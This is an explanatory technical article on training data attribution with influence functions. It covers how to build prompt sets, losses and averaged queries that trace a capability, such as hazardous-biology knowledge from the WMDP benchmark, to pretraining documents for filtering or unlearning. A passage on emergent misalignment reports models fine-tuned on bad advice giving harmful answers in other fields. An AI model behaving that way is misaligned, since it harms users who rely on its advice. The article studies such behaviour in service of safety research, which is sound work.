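# Attributing a Whole Capability to Training Data by Aggregating Influence Estimates

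## What influence scores measure and what a forget set needs

Training data attribution estimates which training documents caused a language model's behaviour, and by how much. Researchers use it to debug models, choose training data and study how models generalise. It could also help developers remove a dangerous capability, such as the ability to assist with dangerous work on pathogens. The model learned that ability from text, so a model trained without the documents that taught it should lack it, but the developer needs a list of those documents to exclude them.

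At present developers can build such a list by topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped every training document that contained two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remainder. These models knew little of the targeted biology, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat text, and showed no observed loss in unrelated abilities. But a topic filter selects documents by subject, so it doesn't show which of the discarded documents produce the ability, or whether documents on other subjects contribute. Influence scores are meant to estimate this from the model itself.

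### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. The loss on a document measures how badly the model predicts it. The more probability the model gives to the words that follow, the lower the loss. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the whole corpus.

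The gradient of a loss holds one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves the parameters down this slope. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes curvature, which is how the slope changes as the parameters move. The same push from one document moves the parameters a long way where the curvature is low but hardly at all where it is high, because there the rest of the corpus holds them in place.

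### The leave-one-out question and its approximation

The cleanest way to measure one document's effect on a model is to retrain the model without that document and compare the results. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call this leave-one-out retraining the "conceptual gold standard". The usual measure is the loss on a query, which is a prompt together with a target text. If the loss is higher without the document, the document was helping. This method needs one training run per document, which is impractical for a corpus like C4, a public web corpus of ordinary research size with 365 million passages.

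Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Deleting a document from a corpus of $N$ documents lowers its weight in the training objective from $1/N$ to zero. An influence function asks what an infinitesimal reduction in that weight would do to the best parameters, and extends the answer in a straight line to full deletion. For a document $m$ the predicted shift in the parameters is

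$$\Delta\theta \approx \tfrac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(m)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $\nabla L(m)$ the document's gradient. Multiplying that shift by the query gradient gives the predicted change in the query loss. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every document and drops out of a ranking, which leaves the influence score:

$$I(m,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(m)$$

A positive score means that removing the document would raise the query loss, so the document helped the behaviour. Papers differ on the sign. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) include a minus sign in their formula because they compute the effect of adding a document on some measured quantity. Their scores have the same sign as the ones above if that quantity is the log-probability of the target text, and the opposite sign if it is the loss.

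A toy model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and three training documents illustrates the formula. The model predicts document $i$ best at the point $(u_i, v_i)$, and the document's loss is $2(u-u_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v-v_i)^2$. The Hessian of the average loss is diagonal, with entries 4 for $u$ and 1 for $v$. Training converges to the mean of the three points, which is $(0, 0)$. The query loss is $5 - u - v$, so its gradient is $(-1, -1)$.

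| Document | Best point | Gradient at (0, 0) | Dot product with query gradient | Influence score | True change in query loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (−4, 0) | 4 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| C | (−1, −2) | (4, 2) | −6 | −3 | −1.5 |

Without the Hessian, A appears twice as important as B. A's gradient is larger, but it lies in the direction of high curvature, where the other documents strongly limit how far the parameters move. Dividing by the curvature puts B ahead of A, and retraining confirms this order. The predicted changes (each score divided by three) are a third too small, but this error becomes negligible in a corpus of millions of documents.

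Removing A and B together raises the query loss by 3, twice the sum of the two separate removals. Influence methods miss this because they add up individual effects. In *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) explicitly state the working assumption that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. Heo and colleagues point to near-duplicates as the standard case where this assumption fails. Deleting one copy of a text has little effect while the other stays in the corpus, but deleting both may have a large effect.

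The derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum with a well-behaved Hessian. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the Hessian of a large network may have no inverse. The common repair is to use a better-behaved approximation of the Hessian and add a small constant to its diagonal. Grosse and colleagues explain that the result instead estimates how the model would change if it had to fit one document more or less well while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. They expect such scores to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. This matters for tracing a capability, which may well depend on such circuits.

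Random starting parameters and document order make two runs on identical data give different models, so leave-one-out is also a noisy measure of a document's effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat that effect as a change in the distribution of outputs over many runs. They find that influence functions arise naturally in this setting without assuming a convex loss, which justifies the method better than the classical derivation does.

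### Stating a fact and causing an answer

People call a document "responsible" for an answer in two senses: it states the information, or removing it from the training data would change what the model does. For factual questions, the documents that fit one sense often differ considerably from those that fit the other.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two on 5,415 facts and a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, placed a sentence stating the fact among its top ten results for 77% of the facts. Their influence method, TrackStar, did so for 50%. They then gave the model one extra training step on each retrieved sentence. The sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the right answer about twice as much as BM25's did, and more than the sentences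 annotated as stating the fact. Many of the influential passages only made an answer more likely in general. For example, a passage saying that a man was born in Amsterdam supports the guess that he spoke Dutch.

That test somewhat favors gradient methods, because the effect of one small training step is close to a product of gradients. But later work that used retraining supports the same conclusion. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), removing every annotated source document and retraining cut accuracy on 50 facts by only 9 points. Removing BM25's selection, which contained 76% of those sources, cut it by 15. Removing equally large selections made by influence methods cut accuracy even more. The model learned the answer pattern for a whole type of question from some of the documents these methods ranked highest.

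In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) worked with small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They filtered out the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that the corpus supported fell by only 3 to 4 points. Of the ten sentences ranked highest for each fact in their Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Filtering had a larger effect on grammar. When they removed the relevant sentences, their largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore", which need a negation nearby, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some abilities therefore depend more than others on the obviously relevant documents, and a developer cannot assume that removing those documents will remove the ability.

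### How researchers check the scores

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well influence scores predict the results of actual retraining. It is defined in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which presents an attribution method that compresses gradients. The LDS uses many random subsets of the training data, all the same size. For each subset, the predicted output is the sum of its documents' influence scores, and the real output comes from a model trained on that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and real outputs, averaged over queries. An LDS of 1 means that the influence scores put the subsets in exactly the right order.

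Park and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to 500 trained models, so it is practical only for small models. Random variation between training runs also lowers the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that when $R$ runs are averaged per subset, this noise divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of the variance due to training noise to the variance due to the data. The estimated $\lambda$ for a standard image classifier is 3.43, so even with five runs per subset a perfect method would score about 0.77. For two small language models, $\lambda$ was much lower, at 0.19 and 0.39.

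A major strength of LDS is that it tests causal predictions about groups, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes as more stable than single removals. However, LDS uses random subsets, which thin out every kind of document about equally, while a developer trying to eliminate a hazardous skill wants to remove one kind almost completely. A good LDS is therefore only indirect evidence that the scores are reliable in that case.

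To compute the tail-patch score, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one extra step on a retrieved document, recorded the change in the target's probability, and averaged this change over the top ten documents and all queries. The score needs no retraining, so it works on large models. It also works where no known source exists, as with the open-ended text in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). In *LoRIF* (2026), methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, apart from one that ranks by similarity of internal representations. The score measures the effect of training on a document once more. If the model has already learned a fact, another copy may barely change the target's probability, however much the earlier copies contributed to learning it.

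The simplest check is recall of known source documents. For facts with annotated sources, recall@10 measures how often a source appears among the ten highest-ranked documents. Mean reciprocal rank gives more credit the higher the first source ranks. Recall can show that a method finds texts that state the answer, but given the retraining results above, neither high nor low recall proves whether the method has found the causes.

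### From one answer to a forget set

An influence score is specific to one query. The gradient of a single question about a virus reflects the name of the virus, the wording, the answer format, and any biological understanding the model uses to answer. Chang and colleagues had to correct for this mixing because documents that merely resembled the question template kept ranking near the top. A ranking for one question may therefore explain the answer well but the skill poorly. The skill is what many different questions have in common, so researchers usually estimate influence on it by averaging over a large set of prompts.

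The final list is a forget set, which contains the documents whose effect on the model the developer wants to remove. The developer can filter them out and retrain, or use unlearning, which alters the finished model instead. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, formally define unlearning for training data $D$ and forget set $F$ as successful if its result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on $D \setminus F$. Their definition takes $F$ as given, but a developer with a hazardous model starts with an ability to remove and has to find an $F$ that would remove it.

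A forget set that removes all of a capability and nothing else may not exist. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that deletion acts on separate pieces of data, while a concept such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule is a pattern across many of them. A narrow forget set leaves enough data for the model to rebuild the ability. In their example, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw him because its training data included people's holiday photographs. A broad set removes the ability, but also much that nobody meant to remove.

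A forget set for a skill therefore has to include the documents that produce the skill, even those that never mention it, and leave out the documents that other abilities depend on. Retraining on the remaining data tests both. Accuracy on new questions about the skill should fall sharply, while accuracy elsewhere should stay about the same. The keyword filter of O'Brien and colleagues already does well on this test for biology, so an influence ranking is worth computing only if it achieves the same effect by removing fewer documents or finds causes that keywords miss.

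## Choosing prompts and a loss that stand for the capability

Only the query gradient in the influence formula depends on the capability; the document gradients and the Hessian are the same whether a developer is tracing virology or long division. The prompts, target texts and loss therefore determine which capability the ranking reflects, and no later step can correct a query that measures the wrong thing.

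### Questions that require the skill

The easiest source of prompts is a benchmark. For hazardous biology, the usual one is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Its biology part has 1,273 four-option questions across six areas, including dual-use virology, bioterrorism and viral vectors that carry genes into cells. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these questions test factual knowledge related to biological risk. Causing harm may also take other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools. A WMDP query can find documents that teach the facts, but it may miss those that teach a model to plan an experiment or work out why one failed.

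Open tasks can come closer to the skill itself. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked models for worked solutions to simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line. They first tried 100 questions of each type and kept only the types on which the model got at least 80% right, since there is little point in tracing an ability the model lacks. Because they had to hold every query gradient in memory at once, they could trace only about 80 questions, half of them factual, so they covered only a few narrow kinds of reasoning.

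Many WMDP questions can be answered without the knowledge they are meant to test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gives the right answer 46% of the time, against 25% for guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had already reported a similar figure, 42%, and noted that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. A query made from such questions partly traces exam technique, so it may rank quizzes above biology texts.

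O'Brien and colleagues found these questions by showing three language models the four options without the question. The models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three answered 405 questions correctly, and deleting those left a "robust" subset of 868.

The deleted questions do measure some biology. The unfiltered model scored 73% on them and 43% on the robust ones, and the strong keyword filter lowered these scores to 49% and 35%. Scores fell more on the deleted questions, perhaps because a model can sometimes pick the right option by knowing that the other three are false. The robust subset is still the safer basis for a query, but it leaves out some of the easier knowledge.

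### How format and wording leak into the query

Even with well-chosen questions, the gradient can reflect the form of the answers more than the capability being tested. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five benchmarks, including trivia, school maths and code, in seven answer formats such as True/False, A–D and JSON. They compared the gradients of the resulting datasets by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for noise, they found a similarity of about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same kind of answer, but about 0 between versions of the same questions with different kinds of answer. The pattern held in models from four families and from the earliest pretraining checkpoints onward.

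*LESS* (2024) presents a widely used method for choosing fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target benchmark. Kim and colleagues examined its published selections and found that when the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool.

The wording of the prompts also affects which training examples an attribution method selects. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the same target questions without changing their content, and used LESS to select the top 5% of training examples for each version. The overlap between two selections, measured as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either, averaged 48% for one model and 40% for another, and fell to 13% for maths problems.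 They raised the averages to 58% and 49% by taking gradients from a single middle layer that was less sensitive to wording and combining the ranking with text similarity.

Both studies used fine-tuning examples and gradient methods without a Hessian. Ordinary web pages seldom have an answer format, so format may affect a pretraining ranking less. But a developer who builds a query from multiple-choice questions can still expect some test-preparation pages near the top of the ranking. TrackStar corrects for prompt templates for this reason.

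### The target text

A query also needs a target text. If the target is the correct answer, the ranking shows which documents made that answer more likely, even where the model gets the question wrong. If the target is the model's own answer, the ranking explains what the model does, including its errors. For a forget set, the correct answer is usually better because the aim is to make that answer less likely.

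When a task takes several steps, the final answer alone, such as "21", shows little of the skill. Ruis and colleagues used the model's full response, including its reasoning. To compare responses of different lengths, they divided each score by the response's information content, which is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to it. But written reasoning is partly ordinary prose, so documents that only teach a step-by-step style can also receive credit.

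A wrong answer to the same question helps to isolate the skill. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked documents by their influence on a correct text $q^+$ minus their influence on an incorrect one $q^-$:

$$\Delta I(m) = I(m,q^+) - I(m,q^-)$$

In the plain influence formula, this is the same as using one query whose gradient is the difference between the two query gradients, so much of what the texts share, such as topic and format, cancels out. For facts and two of their four grammatical patterns, the correct text alone gave a fairly similar ranking. For the other two patterns, reflexives such as "himself" and words such as "anymore", they needed the contrast to find the relevant sentences.

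Multiple-choice benchmarks already include wrong answers to contrast with the correct one. In WMDP, though, the correct option is often the longest, so unless the loss controls for length, the influence estimates would partly reflect a preference for long answers.

### A loss in place of accuracy

Developers care about accuracy, but accuracy has no useful gradient. A model gets a multiple-choice question right when the correct option has the highest probability. A tiny change in the parameters almost never changes which option ranks highest, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Researchers instead use the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the target text, which changes smoothly.

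A change in loss doesn't show whether the model's answer changed. Raising the probability of the correct option from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69, and so does raising it from 30% to 60%, but only the second change guarantees a right answer. A document can therefore rank high because it lowers the loss on questions that the model would get wrong with or without it.

Ruis and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that influence on the loss carries over to accuracy, so they tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed fine-tuning examples chosen by influence and retrained the model. Its accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

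For biology, Quirke and colleagues used the robust WMDP subset as the query and fine-tuned a filtered model on a mixture that was mostly hazardous-biology text. When they repeated the fine-tuning without the 10% most influential tokens, the evaluation loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens instead. The difference is clear, but a developer can't tell from it how many more questions the model would get wrong.

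### Behaviour that only a judge can recognise

Some behaviours have no single correct text. Harmful advice, for example, can take countless forms, although a reader recognises it easily. The Bergson library handles such cases with a loss from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The procedure is as follows:

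1. Write prompts that are likely to elicit the behaviour, and sample several responses to each from the model.
2. Have another language model grade how strongly each response shows the behaviour. This grade is the reward.
3. Group the responses by prompt, drop any without a reward, and subtract the group's mean reward from each one.
4. Multiply the log-probability of each response by its centred reward, add up the products and reverse the sign.
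5. Use the gradient of the result as the query gradient.

For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_k$, rewards $r_k$ and mean reward $\bar r$, the loss is

$$L(q) = -\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)\,\log p(y_k \mid x)$$

Suppose three responses receive rewards of 1, 2 and 9. Subtracting the mean of 4 gives weights of −3, −2 and +5. These add up to zero, so features common to all three responses, such as fluent English, largely cancel out. If all the responses to a prompt receive the same reward, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The prompts must therefore produce the behaviour some of the time, but not always. Anything the judge wrongly rewards as the behaviour also becomes part of the query.

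In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used this kind of query to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one field starts to give harmful answers in others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and sampled ten responses to each of 44 open-ended questions. A judge model graded the responses, and about 45% counted as misaligned.

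Retraining without the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this rate to about 40%, while removing 20% at random barely changed it. Removing the *least* influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The ranking therefore contains information about the behaviour, but training without the most influential 20% still reproduced most of it.

Paulo and colleagues used the same questions to build the query and to evaluate the retrained models, which could make the method look better than it is. They therefore built another query from half of the questions and got the same pattern on the full set. This is a weak check, because half of the test questions were still in the query. Better evidence is that queries built from one of their three groups of questions (everyday advice, worldview and safety) worked reasonably well for the other two.

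### A concept direction as the target

The target can also lie inside the model. While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction among them that corresponds to a concept. They may use a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, or a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query loss with the strength of such a direction. If $a(x)$ is the activation on a test text $x$ and $v$ the direction, the strength is $f_v(x) = v^{\top}a(x)$. The influence is then

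$$I_v(m,x) = -\nabla f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(m)$$

The minus sign is there because $f_v$ rises with the behaviour, while a loss falls.

Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves were bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions and maths with mistakes. They removed the top-ranked examples, retrained, and had a judge score how "evil" the model's answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence on all four datasets and used almost the same amount of compute. Its advantage was smaller on a real dataset of assistant conversations, where it did better when they kept more than 10% of the data but slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when they kept only a very small share.

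One example suggests why ordinary queries did worse. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence led to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence led to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, most of it from the harmful half. Because the plain loss covers every word of an answer, ordinary influence also picks up training data related to incidental words.

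A GRPO loss contrasts good responses with bad ones, but the ordinary queries in this comparison did not, so the advantage over a well-designed query may be smaller. The tests also concerned character traits rather than knowledge. For hazardous biology, a direction that responds only to the subject of pathogens would pick out documents about pathogens, which a keyword filter already finds.

### Documents from one model, queries from another

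Most deployed models go through instruction tuning, further training that teaches them to follow requests. The hazardous answers come from the tuned model, while the documents of interest come from pretraining. Ruis and colleagues therefore computed the document gradients and the Hessian on the base model. They used the tuned model to generate the responses and compute the query gradients.

Attributing an instruction-tuned model's behavior to pretraining documents requires an assumption about how instruction tuning changes each document's effect. Removing a document from pretraining shifts the base model's parameters slightly, and instruction tuning could then shrink, enlarge or redirect that shift. Ruis and colleagues treat the curvature term for instruction tuning as the identity matrix, which in effect assumes that the shift carries over unchanged. This assumption is more plausible for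 a short round of tuning than for a long one.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used the same split for OLMo3-7B, an open model with public training data, because the tuned version follows benchmark prompts more reliably. They also scored queries from the base model for calibration, but all their reported attribution results use the split. Their unlearning tests altered the base model, so they do not check the assumption either.

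For factual knowledge, a developer can often avoid the split. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that had no separate instruction-tuning stage. In one version of WMDP, they left the options out of the prompt, computed the probability of each answer text separately, and took the highest after adjusting for length. This version excludes 197 questions that make no sense without the options. A base model can answer the remaining 1,076 without producing a letter, which also removes one source of format contamination.

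### A checklist for the query

- Check that the prompts cover every part of the skill and that the model does well on them.
- Delete questions that models can answer from the options alone.
- Ask the same questions in several wordings and at least two answer formats, and compare the documents at the top of each ranking.
- Where wrong answers are available, subtract their gradients, using answers of similar length and style.
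- If the queries come from a tuned model, repeat some of them on the base model and see whether the ranking changes.
- Before building the query, set aside prompts on other subtopics and in another format, and use only these to test the retrained model. A drop on the query's own prompts may only mean that the model has lost those particular facts.

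## Averaging influence over many prompts

Each document has one influence score per prompt, but a developer needs a single number to rank the documents. The usual choice is the capability score, the mean of a document's influence over all the prompts. It takes little compute because the developer can average the prompts before scoring any document.

### Averaging the gradients first

For prompts $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the capability score of a document $m$ is

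$$\bar I(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(q_i)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(m) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(q_i)\Big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(m)$$

The Hessian and the document gradient are the same in every term, so they factor out of the sum. The bracket then contains the mean of the query gradients, which is the gradient of the mean loss. A document's mean influence over the prompts therefore equals its influence on the mean loss.

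This works for any score that is linear in the query gradient, including scores for contrastive, GRPO and concept queries. It also works with any approximation of the Hessian, provided every prompt uses the same one.

With 868 prompts and 5 million documents, scoring each prompt separately takes 4.3 billion gradient comparisons, while an averaged query takes 5 million. Averaging also saves memory. Full document gradients are too large to store, so a developer computes each one, compares it with every query and discards it. All the query gradients have to be in memory during this pass, which limited Ruis and colleagues to about 80 questions. An averaged query needs only the memory of one gradient, however many prompts go into it.

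The drawback is that the developer never sees the score for each prompt. A document with a capability score of 0.3 could help a little on every prompt or a lot on a few.

### Giving the prompts comparable weight

In a plain mean, prompts with large gradients count most, even though they aren't necessarily better examples of the skill. Gradient size depends partly on text length. *LESS* reports that longer fine-tuning examples have smaller gradients, because each gradient is an average over many tokens.

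A common remedy is to divide each query gradient by its length (its norm) before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\nabla L(q_i)}{\lVert \nabla L(q_i)\rVert}$$

Each divisor is a fixed number, so normalising only changes each prompt's weight in the mean. The result is still a single vector, and each document needs only one score. Quirke and colleagues use this combination in their example configuration for WMDP's biology questions. However, a prompt that the model answers with near certainty has a tiny gradient, and normalising gives it the same weight as a prompt that is much more informative about the skill.

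Even with normalised gradients, some prompts can get much higher scores than others. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity to score a set of reasoning examples against equal numbers of prompts from seven benchmarks. The examples were mostly about maths, code and logic, but their average influence was highest on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with the shortest answers of the seven. The selection rule from *LESS* then favoured examples for MMLU, but the resulting models often did worse on MMLU than models trained on a random selection.

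Dai and colleagues standardise the scores instead. For each prompt, they subtract the mean score over all training examples and divide by the standard deviation. If a developer averages the standardised scores, the subtraction shifts every document's average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The division is another way to weight the prompts. The developer can estimate the standard deviations from a random sample of documents and build the weights into the averaged gradient, so this method also needs only one score per document.

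### Mean, maximum and counts

The mean is not the only way to combine scores. In this invented example, three documents have scores on four prompts, and a score above 0.25 puts a document in a prompt's top list.

| Document | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Maximum | Top lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 4 |
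| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The mean ranks B first and C last, and the maximum swaps the two. Removing C should make the model worse on prompts 1 and 3 and better on prompts 2 and 4 by the same amount, so it leaves the average loss unchanged.

The mean suits a developer who wants to weaken a skill as a whole, because it predicts the change in average loss. The maximum is better when success on any single prompt would be harmful, for example if each prompt asks for a different dangerous detail. It finds documents that matter a lot for one detail, which the mean can miss. But it ignores negative scores and is sensitive to noise. If a document has no influence on any of 1,000 prompts and the errors in its scores are independent and normally distributed, its highest score will still be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero.

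Counting how often each document appears in the prompts' top lists works well for finding documents that help on many prompts, especially when scores differ in scale from prompt to prompt. The count ignores how far a document's score exceeds the cut-off and any harm the document does on other prompts. Ruis and colleagues took the 5,000 most influential documents for each of the 7B model's reasoning questions, examined the 500 that appeared most often, and found that most were code. Code also made up most of the documents that appeared most often at the bottom of the rankings, where influence is negative, so appearing often near the top doesn't guarantee that a kind of document helps overall.

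A maximum and a count are both nonlinear, so a single query gradient can't produce either. The developer needs a separate score for every pair of document and prompt, which requires either keeping all the query gradients in memory or storing compressed document gradients. *LESS* stores compressed gradients, which took 48 GPU hours to compute for about 270,000 examples. Choosing the best examples for a benchmark then took less than a minute.

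### How many prompts an average needs

The prompts are a sample of all the questions that require the skill, so another sample would give somewhat different capability scores. If a document's influence has standard deviation $s$ across prompts, its mean over $n$ independent prompts has standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$.

A document might have a mean influence of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. If its scores are normally distributed, it helps on about 54% of prompts and hurts on the rest. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.02, as large as the mean. With about 400, it falls to 0.01, which puts the mean two standard errors above zero. With the 868 robust WMDP questions, the mean would be 2.9 standard errors above zero. A document with a mean of 0.1 and the same spread needs only 16 prompts to reach two standard errors, so a small set of prompts is enough to detect strong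 influences but not weak ones.

Two standard errors is a low threshold for a large corpus, because about 114,000 of 5 million documents with no influence on the skill would pass it by chance. Only one or two would pass a threshold of five standard errors, but the document with a mean of 0.02 would need 2,500 prompts to reach it, about twice as many as WMDP's biology part contains. Writing ten versions of each of 40 questions makes 400 prompts, but these estimate a document's influence on new questions little better than the original 40 do.

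A single averaged gradient doesn't show how much a document's score varies across prompts. To estimate this variation, a developer can divide the prompts at random into ten equal groups, average the gradients within each group, and score every document once per group. The mean of a document's ten scores is its capability score, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$ estimates the standard error of that mean. This requires ten query gradients instead of one, still far fewer than one per prompt.

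### Early uses in data selection

Researchers first combined influence scores in these ways to choose training data. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that would most improve a model on chosen target tasks. For each target example, they fitted a datamodel, a linear formula that predicts the loss on that example from the documents in the training set. It has one weight per document, and a negative weight means the document lowers the loss. They estimated the weights with TRAK, averaged them over all the target examples, and kept the documents with the lowest averages. If the effects of documents add up, this selection gives the lowest possible average loss, which is the main theoretical argument for using the mean.

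They applied the method to 217 million passages from C4, using an equal mix of passage completion, reading comprehension and trivia as targets. On average over 15 benchmarks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected passages did as well as a model trained on random data with twice the compute. Selecting passages by textual similarity to reference texts didn't beat random choice. The gains were largest on benchmarks similar to the targets, and using passage completion as the only target lowered accuracy on world knowledge. Selecting data with an averaged query therefore mainly improves the abilities that its prompts cover.

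*LESS* combines the mean and the maximum. MMLU, for instance, has 57 subjects with five sample questions each. The method averages the questions' gradients within each subject, measures the cosine similarity between each average and each training example's gradient, and scores the example by its highest similarity to any subject. An example can therefore be selected because it helps with law alone. On three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected 5% of the data scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher than one trained on a random 5%. On one of the three, it also beat a model trained on all the data.

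Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 for each of seven benchmarks. The gradient method from *LESS* averaged 44.2 points, while a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations averaged 46.4. The researchers combined scores from different prompts with a round-robin rule, taking the best remaining example for each prompt in turn, because this worked best in their pilot experiments. When they selected one dataset for several tasks, taking turns among the tasks also worked better than averaging their scores.

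*ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for selecting 20% of a fine-tuning dataset, using a model that handles both images and text. A random 20% reached 95.8% of the full dataset's performance across ten benchmarks. Adding up each example's average influence on the benchmarks reached 96.4%, taking the maximum reached 96.1%, and standardising the scores before adding them reached 96.8%. Voting did best, at 98.6%. Under this rule, an example gets one vote for each benchmark where its score is in the top 20%, and the examples with the most votes are selected. Voting ignores the scale of the scores, which helps explain why it did well, since their standard deviation was more than six times as large on one benchmark as on another.

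These results don't show which rule is best for a forget set. A training selection should avoid near-duplicates because they waste space, but a forget set has to include them because any copy left behind may preserve the skill. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also points out that the examples with the most influence on a model's past training aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. The WMDP experiment by Quirke and colleagues is closer to the removal problem, but it used only an averaged query and didn't compare the mean with other rules.

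### Shared procedures and separate facts

A mean represents its prompts well only if the same documents influence all of them. The most detailed evidence comes from Ruis and colleagues, who studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from the models' shared pretraining data. They gave each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 reasoning questions. The 7B model's reasoning questions were 20 on two-step arithmetic and 20 on the slope of a line. The 35B model got the same slope questions and 20 linear equations to solve.

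Two questions' scores across the 5 million documents are highly correlated when the same documents help, and the same documents hurt, on both questions. In the 7B model, the average correlation between pairs of slope questions was 0.32. For factual questions, it was only 0.06 in the 7B model and 0.03 in the 35B model. Scores for questions of different types were mostly uncorrelated, even when both questions required reasoning.

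Some correlation could come from similar wording. To check this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control prompts that resembled the real questions but needed no reasoning or recall. One stated that the slope of a line was −22 and then asked for the slope. In the 7B model, the document scores for this prompt had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions. As a stricter test, they found the highest correlation between any question in a group and any prompt outside it, then counted the pairs of questions within the group that had a higher correlation.

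| Questions | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 73% |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 63% |
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 44% |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 18% |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.6% |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 | 0% |

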